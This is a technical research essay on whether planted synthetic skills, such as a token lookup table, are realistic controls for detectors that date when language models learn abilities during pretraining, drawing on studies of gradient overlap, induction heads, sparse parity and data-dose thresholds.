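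Stranger canaries aren't always easier to detect. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on company emails using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Canaries written by a language model at a high randomness setting, which made them odd but partly natural, were easier to detect than strings of random tokens or repeated pairs of rare tokens. Very random text worked best for testing whether the model had seen a canary, while moderately random text worked best for getting the model to complete one.

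Mitchell and colleagues suggest that text too far from the familiar distribution may be hard to learn with so few trainable weights. They also found that memorization peaked at a higher level of randomness when more weights were trainable. Pretraining updates every weight, so novelty probably helps detection more there than in their experiment. But canary tests check whether a finished model has memorized a string, and none of these results shows how well a detector can date a skill.

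### Cloned languages: new symbols with natural structure

The lookup task has both novel tokens and an unusual structure, so it can't show which makes it separable. Cloned languages can isolate the effect of novel tokens. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) duplicated the whole vocabulary of an English model and wrote some of the training text in the copied symbols. The clone has the same grammar, meanings and statistics as English but shares no tokens with it.

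They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens. To see how much the two languages shared, they measured the cosine similarity of the gradients from equivalent sentences, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. They also calculated token efficiency, which is the amount of text a single-language model would need to reach the same performance, divided by the amount the bilingual model saw. A value of 2 means the single-language model would need twice as much text. The efficiencies below are for the second language in each pair.

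| Language pair | Gradient similarity, 50/50 split | Gradient similarity, 90/10 split | Token efficiency, 50/50 split | Token efficiency, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and its clone | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| English and French, separate vocabularies | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| English and French, merged vocabulary | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 1.27 |

When the data was split evenly between two otherwise identical languages, changing the symbols was enough to make their gradients almost unrelated. The model learned English twice, and did so slightly worse than two separate models each trained on half the data. This supports the objection, because novel tokens alone can create nearly orthogonal structure.

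At the 90/10 split, however, where English dominated, the model reused much of what it had learned from English for the clone, even though the two shared no symbols. This split is the better comparison because planted data is always a small minority. A natural skill written in novel tokens might therefore overlap heavily with ordinary text. French fits the objection even less well. It is natural data, but at 90/10 its gradients overlapped with those of English much less than the clone's did.

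The 0.53 figure doesn't apply directly to planted skills. The model saw about 120 million tokens of the clone, but it might learn the lookup table after about five million planted tokens, before much sharing has had time to develop. In the closest test of late introduction, Schäfer and colleagues trained on English for the first half of the run and only on the clone for the second. The clone's perplexity was 31.4, worse than the 25.3 for a model trained from scratch on the same amount of text. The lower learning rate in the second half may explain some of that difference, and a planted run would keep the English. A direct test would add the clone at 0.1% from step 20,000 and leave the rest of the run unchanged.

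Schäfer and colleagues found that leaving a small part of the vocabulary uncopied, and so shared, also noticeably improved performance in an even split. A team could therefore reduce the effect of novel tokens without removing all of them.

### New symbols in natural text

A defender of planted skills can reply that ordinary text is also full of new symbols, such as names of people, names of programming libraries, and scripts the model has rarely seen. In *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, Rossi et al. (2025) give cryptographic hashes, SSH keys and shortened URLs as examples of random strings in common training sets.

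Unseen symbols are new to the model as strings, but mostly not as tokens. A tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar name into shorter pieces that are already in its vocabulary. The model has trained on those pieces many times, so only their combination is new. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about canaries, saying that out-of-vocabulary tokens could not occur in real user data. The main exceptions to this training are special tokens that developers reserve for later use. Panda and colleagues note that some of these are untrained in Llama and Mistral models.

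Planted names also tend to enter training more abruptly than natural ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a natural name that makes up one token in a million appears about twice per step from the beginning of a Pythia-sized run, rather than suddenly appearing 100 times per step from step 20,000. Even a planted task made entirely of English words would have this unnaturally sharp start.

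A simple compromise is to spell each made-up symbol with two or three existing tokens. The symbols would still be new to the model, but their pieces would have trained embeddings and their initial loss would be much lower than 18.4 nats.

### What familiar tokens cost

Using whole familiar words removes more of the novelty, but it makes it harder to define when the model acquires the skill. Suppose the team uses 64 common nouns, and six of the pairs are natural partners, such as "salt" and "pepper". If the model already gets those six right half the time and guesses on the rest, its accuracy before it learns the table is about 6%, compared with 1.6% from guessing alone. An alarm before step 20,000 is also no longer certain to be false, because the model could have learned to pair salt with pepper from recipes at step 3,000.

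Other pairs will be harder to learn than before. A model that already predicts "pepper" after "salt" has to override that prediction to learn the pair "salt" and "river". If it learns the easier half of the table by step 22,000 and the harder half by step 26,000, a detector that raises an alarm at step 24,000 is late for the first half and early for the second.

Panda and colleagues saw signs of this competition in models trained with added noise to protect privacy. For GPT-2 small, they estimated the minimum leakage at 0.84 when random tokens came before the secret and 0.63 when a real conversation did. They think the conversation's natural continuations competed with the secret.

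Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, measured competition more directly. They put a pair of tokens in a model's prompt and, before the model had learned the pairing, measured how similar the second token's internal representation was to those of other tokens that could have followed the first. They call the typical similarity "vocabulary interference". In a small follow-up, pairs of real English words had higher interference than the synthetic pairs.

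Kolling and colleagues then repeated each pair in the prompt until the model could reliably predict the second token from the first. Real words also changed the internal pattern of this learning. The two tokens' representations moved apart mainly when they had been moderately similar in synthetic pairs, whereas in real-word pairs they moved further apart the more similar they had been. A detector that compares activations might therefore respond differently to the same table in a different vocabulary. This evidence is fairly indirect, because the models learned within a prompt, without changing their weights. The synthetic pairs were also made of existing tokens, which the researchers had selected to cover a wide range of similarity.

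A team can limit the blurring by testing the last checkpoint before exposure and removing pairs the model already favours. It can also draw a new random table for each run, so that a few strong associations don't determine the result, and record the onset of each pair separately.

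## How natural abilities overlap and hide one another

Writing the lookup table in familiar words would remove only some of the differences between it and a natural ability. Nothing else in the training data would depend on the table, so the model would still learn it more or less in isolation. Natural abilities share training examples and internal components, and many form at the same time. A method that easily finds an isolated skill may therefore miss a similar one that overlaps with others forming alongside it.

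### Measuring overlap between gradients

At a given checkpoint, let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss on planted text and $g_n$ the gradient on natural text. The usual measure of their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_p, g_n) = \frac{\langle g_p, g_n\rangle}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_n\|}$$

A planted task has orthogonal structure if this cosine is close to 0. With learning rate $\eta$, one small step of gradient descent on planted text changes the loss on natural text by about $-\eta\,\langle g_p, g_n\rangle$. If the cosine is 0, then to a first approximation, learning the table neither helps nor hurts the model's predictions on natural text.

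Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured this overlap while pretraining OLMo models. They replaced the first few tokens of some training sequences with a comparison problem, which required the model to learn a hidden ranking of 100 tokens from the ordinary vocabulary. The cosine between the planted task's gradient and the gradient from other text averaged less than 0.0001 (± 0.02) in a model with a billion parameters and 0.10 (± 0.09) in one with 20 million. A planted task's gradient can therefore be nearly orthogonal to that of natural text even when the task uses only ordinary tokens, and the same task may overlap more in a smaller model. But the measurements covered only selected neurons in the first layer, so the overlap across the whole network could differ.

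Low overlap also occurs with natural text. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) swapped individual passages, some of them fluent prose, into single training batches and found that the resulting change in the gradient was largely orthogonal to the batch's own gradient. The gradients from English and French also barely overlapped in Schäfer and colleagues' models.

The format of the text can also matter more than its content. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared gradients from question-and-answer pairs and from documents, both written by a language model from the same source material. Gradients from question-and-answer pairs on different subjects had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, while those from question-and-answer pairs and documents on the same subject had a similarity of at most 0.26. Much of the lookup task's isolation may therefore come from its rigid template, and a team might reduce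 that isolation by writing the lookup pairs as prose. Similarly, a planted quiz formatted like the natural quizzes in the training data could have a high cosine similarity to them even if it tested an unrelated ability.

A team needs the same measurement for natural abilities to decide whether the lookup task is unusually isolated. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe a way to find candidate abilities. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, computed each token's gradient separately, and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. One group consisted of continuations of numbered sequences. In most groups the next token was always the same, though usually for a coherent reason. A team could measure how much each group's gradient overlaps with that of the remaining text, then see where the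 lookup task falls in that range.

The timing of two skills can be linked even when their cosine is exactly 0. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times they expected, and nearly all of its progress came after the network had finished learning the common one.

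Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the optimizer, Adam. They explain it using a simpler, related optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of the total gradient. While the common task has the larger gradient, it determines nearly every sign and the rare task makes no progress. Once the model has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks and the rare task determines the signs. The end of a natural transition might set off a planted one in the same way. A detector that responded only to the natural transition would then seem to have found the planted skill.

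### Why transitions disappear from the total loss

Suppose a model learns one skill every 500 steps, each skill removes the same amount of loss $A$, and each follows a logistic curve:

$$L(t) = \sum_k \frac{A}{1 + e^{(t - 500k)/s}}$$

The time scale $s$ sets how abruptly a skill is learned. Going from 10% to 90% learned takes about $4.4s$ steps. The loss falls by an average of $A/500$ per step regardless of $s$, but the variation around that average depends strongly on $s$.

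| Time scale | Steps from 10% to 90% learned | Fastest fall, relative to average | Slowest fall, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 220 | 2.50 | 0.13 |
| 100 steps | 440 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| 200 steps | 880 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 500 steps | 2,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a time scale of 50 steps, the loss falls 19 times as fast in the middle of a transition as between transitions, so each skill is visible in the loss curve. With a time scale of 500 steps, four or five skills are partly learned at any moment, and the slope varies by less than one part in a million. The total loss is then practically a straight line, even though the model is still learning skills one after another.

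A planted skill that removes only as much loss as each natural skill can still stand out in the loss curve if it is learned more abruptly. If its time scale is 50 steps and the natural skills have a time scale of 500, the loss briefly falls at 3.5 times its normal rate. If the planted skill also has a time scale of 500, the loss falls at most 25% faster than normal. A team that wants a realistic control should therefore measure how long the planted skill takes to go from 10% to 90% learned and compare that with the durations of the natural transitions it cares about.

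Real training is messier, because improvement on some tokens often comes at the expense of others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much the changes in individual tokens' losses cancel out:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

$D$ is 0 if every token improves and approaches 1 if gains and losses cancel almost completely. In models with 14 to 472 million parameters, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, around the time the total loss began falling much more slowly. At 0.95, the model gets worse by 47.5 nats on some tokens for every 52.5 nats it improves on others. Mircea and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to this cancellation. Cancellation reduced the net improvement tenfold, while the average size of the changes shrank by only a factor of 1.5.

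A natural ability that emerges after this point may greatly reduce the loss on its own examples while barely changing the total loss. This mostly doesn't happen with a planted task that has orthogonal structure, because learning it takes little away from anything else.

### Sparse parity and skills that depend on each other

Researchers often use sparse parity to study many transitions at once. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network receives a string of random bits and has to output the parity of a few of them, but it isn't given their positions.

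Michaud and colleagues combined 500 such tasks in one data set. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on to indicate the task, and 100 random bits, three of which determined the answer. The most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Finding the three bits for one task doesn't help the network find those for another, so these skills are about as independent as skills can be. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) represents them as uncorrelated functions. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad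 as the median task's transition.

This kind of overlap is fairly easy to undo. Each input depends on only one skill, so a detector that separates the inputs by task will pick up every transition clearly. This may not work on natural text. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or many. The result concerns model size rather than training time, and it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that a token's loss typically drops once during a run. Michaud and colleagues also warn that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run at each size.

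Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the task so that skills could build on one another. More than one control bit could be on at once, and the answer was the parity of all the bits belonging to the tasks those control bits selected. They used four simple tasks of four bits each and a composite task that required the parity of all 16. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when the training data included the simple tasks, and none of the 40 did when it contained only the composite task.

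The step at which a model learns a skill like this depends on what else is in the data. If a team planted the skill at step 20,000, it might appear quickly, slowly or never, depending on whether the model already had the parts. Detectors would also be harder to score, because an alarm raised when the parts form could count as an early warning or as a false alarm.

Minniti and colleagues' composite tasks show how such a skill can be learned in two steps. Each answer combined two parities, one unique to the task and one shared with other tasks, and was 0 only if both were 1. A network that has learned neither parity can always answer 1 and be right 75% of the time, with a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the unique parity, its loss falls to 0.5 bits, because that parity determines the answer on half the inputs and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely on the rest. In one task that they highlight,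 the loss paused near 0.5 bits before it collapsed. Accuracy at the pause would still be 75%, so a team that used accuracy to date when the skill was learned would miss the first step.

The order in which a network learns the same set of skills can also depend on how often it sees each one. Minniti and colleagues varied how often the network saw complex problems, which built on simpler ones. When the complex problems were only 1.1 times as common as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the complex ones first, apparently by a more direct route. A team that designs a planted skill to build on a natural one therefore has to check that the model learned it that way.

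Unrelated skills can become entangled inside a network too. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two composite tasks with no bits in common, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first task recoverable. Often the pruned network could still recover some of the second task, although this varied a lot between runs. A detector that reads activations might therefore show two independent skills as overlapping.

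### Finding the digits but missing the carries

The addition experiment by Kangaslahti and colleagues contained an easy transition and a hard one in the same model: raw loss curves revealed the digit positions but not the carries. The method that did find the carries, POLCA, works in four steps:

1. Every 200 training steps, find the direction in parameter space in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen. This gives 50 directions. Discard any along which the average loss rose over training.
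2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along $b$. If $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters at checkpoint $t$, this is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature.

3. Add up these changes over training to get a separate loss curve for each example in each direction.
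4. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

An example can belong to a different group in each direction. For instance, a digit that requires both ordinary addition and a carry can be grouped with other digits in the same position in one direction and with other carries in another. Grouping by raw loss puts each example in only one group.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted the groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They compared POLCA with an earlier method that splits the loss by individual parameter.

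| What the method groups | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

POLCA had an advantage in this comparison because it could search dozens of directions for a good group, while raw loss had a single set of groups. But POLCA's second- and third-best groups were still 95% and 90% carries, and each group had to contain at least 150 tokens, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The choice of directions mattered mainly for finding late breakthroughs. With random directions, the best group was still 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough.

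The objection to planted skills is right in this very small example. If a team had chosen the digit positions as its positive controls, grouping by raw loss would have passed the test. The team would have had no reason to suspect that the method would miss carrying, even though the model was learning both from the same examples.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Grouping by raw loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training, in the fairly simple skill of continuing a noun made up of several tokens. POLCA found later breakthroughs that the raw loss didn't show, including one in predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, a group of noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from a group of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. This resembles the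 cancellation that Mircea and colleagues measured.

The English results are weaker evidence than the addition results because nobody knows when the model learned these patterns, and because the researchers refined the groups' labels by hand. Raw loss curves revealed fewer transitions than POLCA did, but some of POLCA's transitions may not be real. Using the method on a large model would also take a lot of computing resources, since it needs frequent checkpoints and information about the curvature of the loss.

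### Some natural transitions are sharp

Some natural transitions are about as easy to see as anything a team could plant. If every natural ability were instead as hard to see as carrying, planted skills would be very poor controls.

Induction heads are the clearest example. Howe gave Pythia models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much better they predicted the second copy. After 1.07 billion training tokens, the advantage was 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint Howe examined, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, so the models gave the correct token roughly 16,000 times as much probability in the second copy as in the first. The score for the attention pattern rose from 0.02 to 0.93. The change could have been gradual between those checkpoints, but it took at most a doubling of the training data.

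Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found another sharp transition in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This syntactic attention structure formed abruptly in all three runs, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model became more accurate at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

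Chen and colleagues found the same transitions with continuous measures, which addresses the common objection that all-or-nothing scores like accuracy can make steady progress look sudden. They also tested whether the attention structure was necessary by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended strongly to grammatically related words. When they kept the penalty throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur.

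Even this conspicuous drop in the loss contained two transitions, one in attention and one in grammatical ability, and a detector that tracked only the total loss could easily report them as one. The attention structure also competed with some other strategy. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the loss had an earlier break, at around step 6,000, which they interpret as the model learning the other strategy. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model at step 100,000, but the benefit was no longer significant after longer training.

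Grammatical ability can also develop much more gradually. According to *Crosscoding Through Time*, Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model learned some easier cases, such as irregular plurals, by about 1 billion tokens. It learned harder ones, such as sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb, by 4 billion. In OLMo-1B the rise was more staggered, with changes at 2 billion and 4 billion tokens and a final consolidation near 33 billion.

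Whether the rise in Pythia counts as broad depends partly on the scale. It ended within the first 1.4% of training, so it would look abrupt on a plot of the whole run. But the number of training tokens grew about 31-fold from the start of the rise to its end, compared with at most a doubling for induction heads and a factor of 1.5 for the drop in BERT's loss. A team could therefore use induction heads to check a detector's timing fairly precisely. Agreement as a whole has no single checkpoint that is the obvious date, so a team would do better to date each type of sentence separately.

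### When one component serves several abilities

Overlap also makes false alarms more likely, because a component that usually appears before one ability may be useful for something else. This is why Howe's alarm rule worked perfectly in one artificial language and failed completely in another.

The rule tracks attention heads that attend to the previous token, which form the first half of the induction mechanism, and raises an alarm when the strength of this pattern passes 0.10. In the first language, each token depended only on the one before it, apart from some repeated passages. Outside those passages, the model needs only the current token to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token is useful only for copying repetitions. When Howe removed the repetitions, the pattern never exceeded 0.061, so the rule raised no alarms.

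In 30 runs with repetition, the rule also triggered a median of 975 steps before the model acquired the copying ability. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well by when the ability would arrive, but it triggered a median of only 50 steps ahead.

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. Each next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one, so attending to the previous token was useful even without repetition. As a result, the rule gave false alarms between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe's combined rule, which also requires early signs of copying, avoided them. In ten runs where induction heads could form, the combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and ranked the runs perfectly by when they acquired the heads.

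Natural text is probably more like the second language, because attending to the previous token should help with many things, such as completing a word that the tokenizer has split. Howe found that the pattern appeared before induction heads in seven sets of public models from the Pythia and OLMo families. But all seven sets later acquired induction heads, so the rule could not have produced a false alarm.

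The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size stretched the gap between alarm and acquisition by a factor of about 2.3. The ratio of the acquisition step to the alarm step was more stable. It was typically about 1.19 across 80 runs, and a range based on it contained all five acquisition steps in a fresh test. A team that measures a 975-step warning on a planted skill therefore shouldn't expect the same number of steps in a run with different settings.

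All of this evidence is from small systems. Apart from the public checkpoints, Howe's language experiments used artificial languages, models with at most two layers, one ability and a single consumer graphics card. The results from the second language prove that shared components can ruin a detector, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in a large model.

In Howe's grokking experiments, one detector examined a network's internal representations without labels. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. Howe had altered the training of some networks to change when they would generalize. In a confirmation test with fresh runs, the detector raised false alarms in networks that never generalized, and its signal mostly reflected the altered training rather than the approach of the ability. Planting data also alters training, so a detector that reacts to the change in the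 data could pass a planted-skill test unless the team also runs it on a sham insertion.

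## Clean objectives compared with the scattered signal in natural text

A planted skill could overlap with natural abilities and still be a poor substitute for them because it is too easy to learn. The lookup task has one right answer to every question, no mistakes in its training data, a single template, and several examples of every pair at each step. A model learning a natural ability rarely gets any of these advantages. A "clean" objective may mean one with any of these four properties, but each affects the learning curve differently, and a team can change each one independently.

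### One right answer and no mistakes

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on questions that each had $K$ possible answers, plus a short code that determined which one was right. Within a few hundred steps the loss fell to $\ln K$, the loss of a model that ignores the code and guesses evenly among the $K$ answers. It stayed there, often for thousands of steps, and then dropped sharply to nearly zero. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports a similar curve for small models learning tasks such as moving sums. These models also reach a partial solution before the loss drops.

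The number of possible answers per question didn't affect how long the plateau lasted. With 10,000 training examples, Sahasrabudhe's model took about 1,600 steps to leave the plateau, whether each question had 5 possible answers or 36. With 20,000 examples, it took about 3,950. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the runs that Sahasrabudhe repeated varied a lot, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. If the pattern holds in larger models, a team could make a planted transition fainter by reducing the number of possible answers, and delay it by adding more examples.

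Learning the lookup table leaves only one possible answer, which lowers the loss on each answer by up to 4.16 nats. Natural abilities often leave several possible answers. For example, if learning a rule of grammar narrows 20 equally likely next words to 10, applying the rule perfectly lowers the loss by only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, a sixth as much.

Mistakes in the training data also shrink the drop. If 20% of the lookup answers are random wrong symbols, a model that knows the whole table can do no better than to give the right symbol a probability of 80% and share the rest among the other 63. Its loss is then

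$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{63} \approx 1.33 \text{ nats}$$

so learning the table lowers the loss by 2.83 nats instead of 4.16. If half the answers are wrong, the drop is only 1.39 nats. In both cases the right symbol remains by far the most probable, so the model would still get every answer right on a held-out test without mistakes. Noise can therefore make a transition harder to see in the loss without lowering the final score on the test that dates it.

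Noise can also delay the transition. Sahasrabudhe replaced some training answers with other possible answers to the same questions. The model left the plateau after 410,000 tokens without noise, 640,000 with 10% noise and 6.55 million with 20%. The wrong answers made each update more random and also weakened the evidence for the right answer, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Noise may change the shape of the learning curve less than its timing. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that many of the learning patterns in a parity task persisted when moderate noise was added.

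### A fixed template

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) hid 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, in random filler text. They used ten templates, which differed in the statistics of the filler, the positions of the two tokens, or both, and each fact appeared in one to nine of them. The more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the models took to recall it, even in templates where they had already seen it.

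A model that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often failed to recall it in a new one. Extra training didn't fix this when token positions varied between templates, but when the positions were always the same, the model was only slightly slower to learn. After 3,000 steps, an intermediate number of templates gave the best recall in new templates, but by 16,000 steps the models with the most templates had caught up.

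The date a model acquires a planted skill therefore depends on the format of the test. The lookup test has the same format as the training lines, so it probably gives the earliest possible date. A test that asked for the same pairs in ordinary sentences might give a much later date, or none. The model learns a natural ability from text in many forms, so the learning curve for that ability is likely to rise more slowly but depend less on the wording of the test.

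A fixed template also makes it easier for the model to find the part of the text that matters. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small models on sequences in which only one position was relevant to the answer. The length of the plateau was roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{T}{B}\right)^{0.8}$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $B$ is the number of times the relevant item appears. If this held over a wide enough range, the plateau would last 16 times as long with 512 tokens as with 16. Repeating the relevant item eight times would make it about five times shorter. The exponents changed with the optimizer and the architecture, so a team couldn't use them to predict a date in a large model. But two planted tasks with the same facts could have very different dates because one puts the clue in a short line and the other puts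 it in a long passage.

Very uniform text may also stop being useful for training sooner. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares mathematics problems written by two small language models. The model that wrote a complete problem and solution every time produced worse training data than the one that did so only 68% of the time. The paper attributes this to "template collapse", in which repetitive text leaves little more to learn. This evidence is about the overall quality of training data, but it suggests that a model could learn quickly from a planted skill with a rigid template, then learn almost nothing more from it.

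### How dose decides whether a transition happens

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each person had five attributes, such as a birth city and an employer, and each attribute had five possible sentence templates. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of these mixtures and tested how many attributes the models could recall, averaging the results over three runs.

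| Biographies as a share of training tokens | Attributes recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Each row describes the end of separate runs, so the jump is between mixtures rather than between checkpoints. More training didn't make up for a low share of biographies. Gu and colleagues continued a run with 20% biographies to 512 billion tokens, by which point the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. Whether a team has a transition to detect therefore depends partly on the mixture it chooses, since planting the biographies at 45% would produce one and planting them at 20% would not.

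The loss on held-out biographies showed the same jump, so the threshold isn't an artefact of scoring recall as right or wrong. It isn't limited to facts either, since Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they planted examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points.

They explain the threshold as competition for the model's limited capacity. Suppose that the loss on web text is $C + AM^{-\alpha}$ when the model devotes a capacity of $M$ to it. If biographies are a share $r$ of the data, one more unit of capacity for web text lowers the total loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. Spending that unit on a fact lowers it by $rp$, where $p$ is the fact's frequency within the biographies. A model that uses its capacity as well as possible learns the fact only if

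$$rp > (1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Below that point, web text is the better use of capacity however long training lasts. The required frequency falls as the model gets larger. Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283, which predicts that the required frequency is proportional to $M^{-1.283}$, and they measured an exponent of −1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large could learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

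The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so the dose alone can be misleading. In Gu and colleagues' training data, each biography appeared roughly once per 110 million tokens at a 30% dose. The lookup task has only 64 pairs, so each pair appears about once per 140,000 tokens at a 0.1% dose, more than 700 times as often. The task is therefore likely to be well above any such threshold, although its dose is 300 times lower.

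Small changes near the threshold can have large effects. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on data that included 56.25% of a set of 1.28 million biographies, and it learned about 40% of the attributes. When they included 62.5%, each biography appeared slightly less often, and the model learned almost nothing. A model could fail to learn a planted skill in the same way if a team enlarged the lookup table without raising the dose.

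Natural facts also seem to have frequency thresholds. Gu and colleagues estimated how popular a fact had to be, measured by Wikipedia page views, before models from three public families answered reliably. This threshold was generally lower for larger models. Natural facts differ in both frequency and difficulty, so they cross their thresholds at different points. Gu and colleagues therefore expect sharp transitions to be less apparent in mixed real data. Identical planted biographies cross together, which makes the transition look sharper.

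A team could make its planted data less uniform by showing some facts more often than others, but this also changes when the model learns them. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that the plateau before a model begins to recall people's attributes grows almost in proportion to the number of people. Showing some people more often shortened the plateau, because the model could develop the necessary attention patterns from them, but the model then learned more slowly about the people it saw least.

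### Entity comparison at four doses

A dose high enough to produce a transition can also remove the stages that normally come before it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, by Chan and colleagues, tests this using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France appears about three times as often in the pretraining data. A model that names the more familiar country will therefore answer wrongly, and a model that always names the country in a particular position may too.

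Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of text, which each model saw twice. They replaced 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the text with sentences that correctly compared the sizes of two countries, using the test's exact template. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's answers from the countries' frequency, position and true size. They measured how much worse the regression became without each factor.

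| Dose | Frequency phase | Position phase | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200 | lasts to the end | never |
| 0.01% | peaks at step 200 | lasts to the end | never |
| 0.1% | peaks at step 200 | short | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | peaks at step 200 | absent | within 1,000 steps |

All the planted sentences had one right answer, a fixed template and no mistakes. The position phase survived at a dose of 0.1% and vanished at 1%, so it vanished because of the higher dose and not because of the other clean properties.

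Memorized comparisons don't seem to explain the results. In a further run, Chan and colleagues left 20% of the country pairs out of the planted sentences, and the model came to rely on the countries' true sizes about as much for these pairs as for the others. They ran this check only at the highest dose, 1%.

The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models, which had no planted comparisons in their training data. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare countries by their true size after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters went through the frequency phase and then stayed in the position phase.

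Chan and colleagues also tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each with one variant asking for the larger item and one asking for the smaller. The frequency strategy dominated at the first checkpoint in 15 of the 18 variants. The model skipped some phases, but the rest mostly appeared in the same order. Other runs had exceptions. For example, when they repeated the start of training for the 1-billion-parameter model, true box-office earnings best predicted its answers about films at every checkpoint in the first 1,000 steps.

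The accuracy curves are a poor guide to these phases. Chan and colleagues tested every pair in both orders, so a model that always names the second country gets exactly half the answers right. The frequency strategy is often right because larger countries tend to get more mentions. The accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 68% at 17 billion tokens to 54% at 26 billion, probably because it was moving from the frequency strategy to the position strategy. A stage detector that raised an alarm there would have found a real change in how the model answers, but a team scoring it by accuracy gains would record a false alarm.

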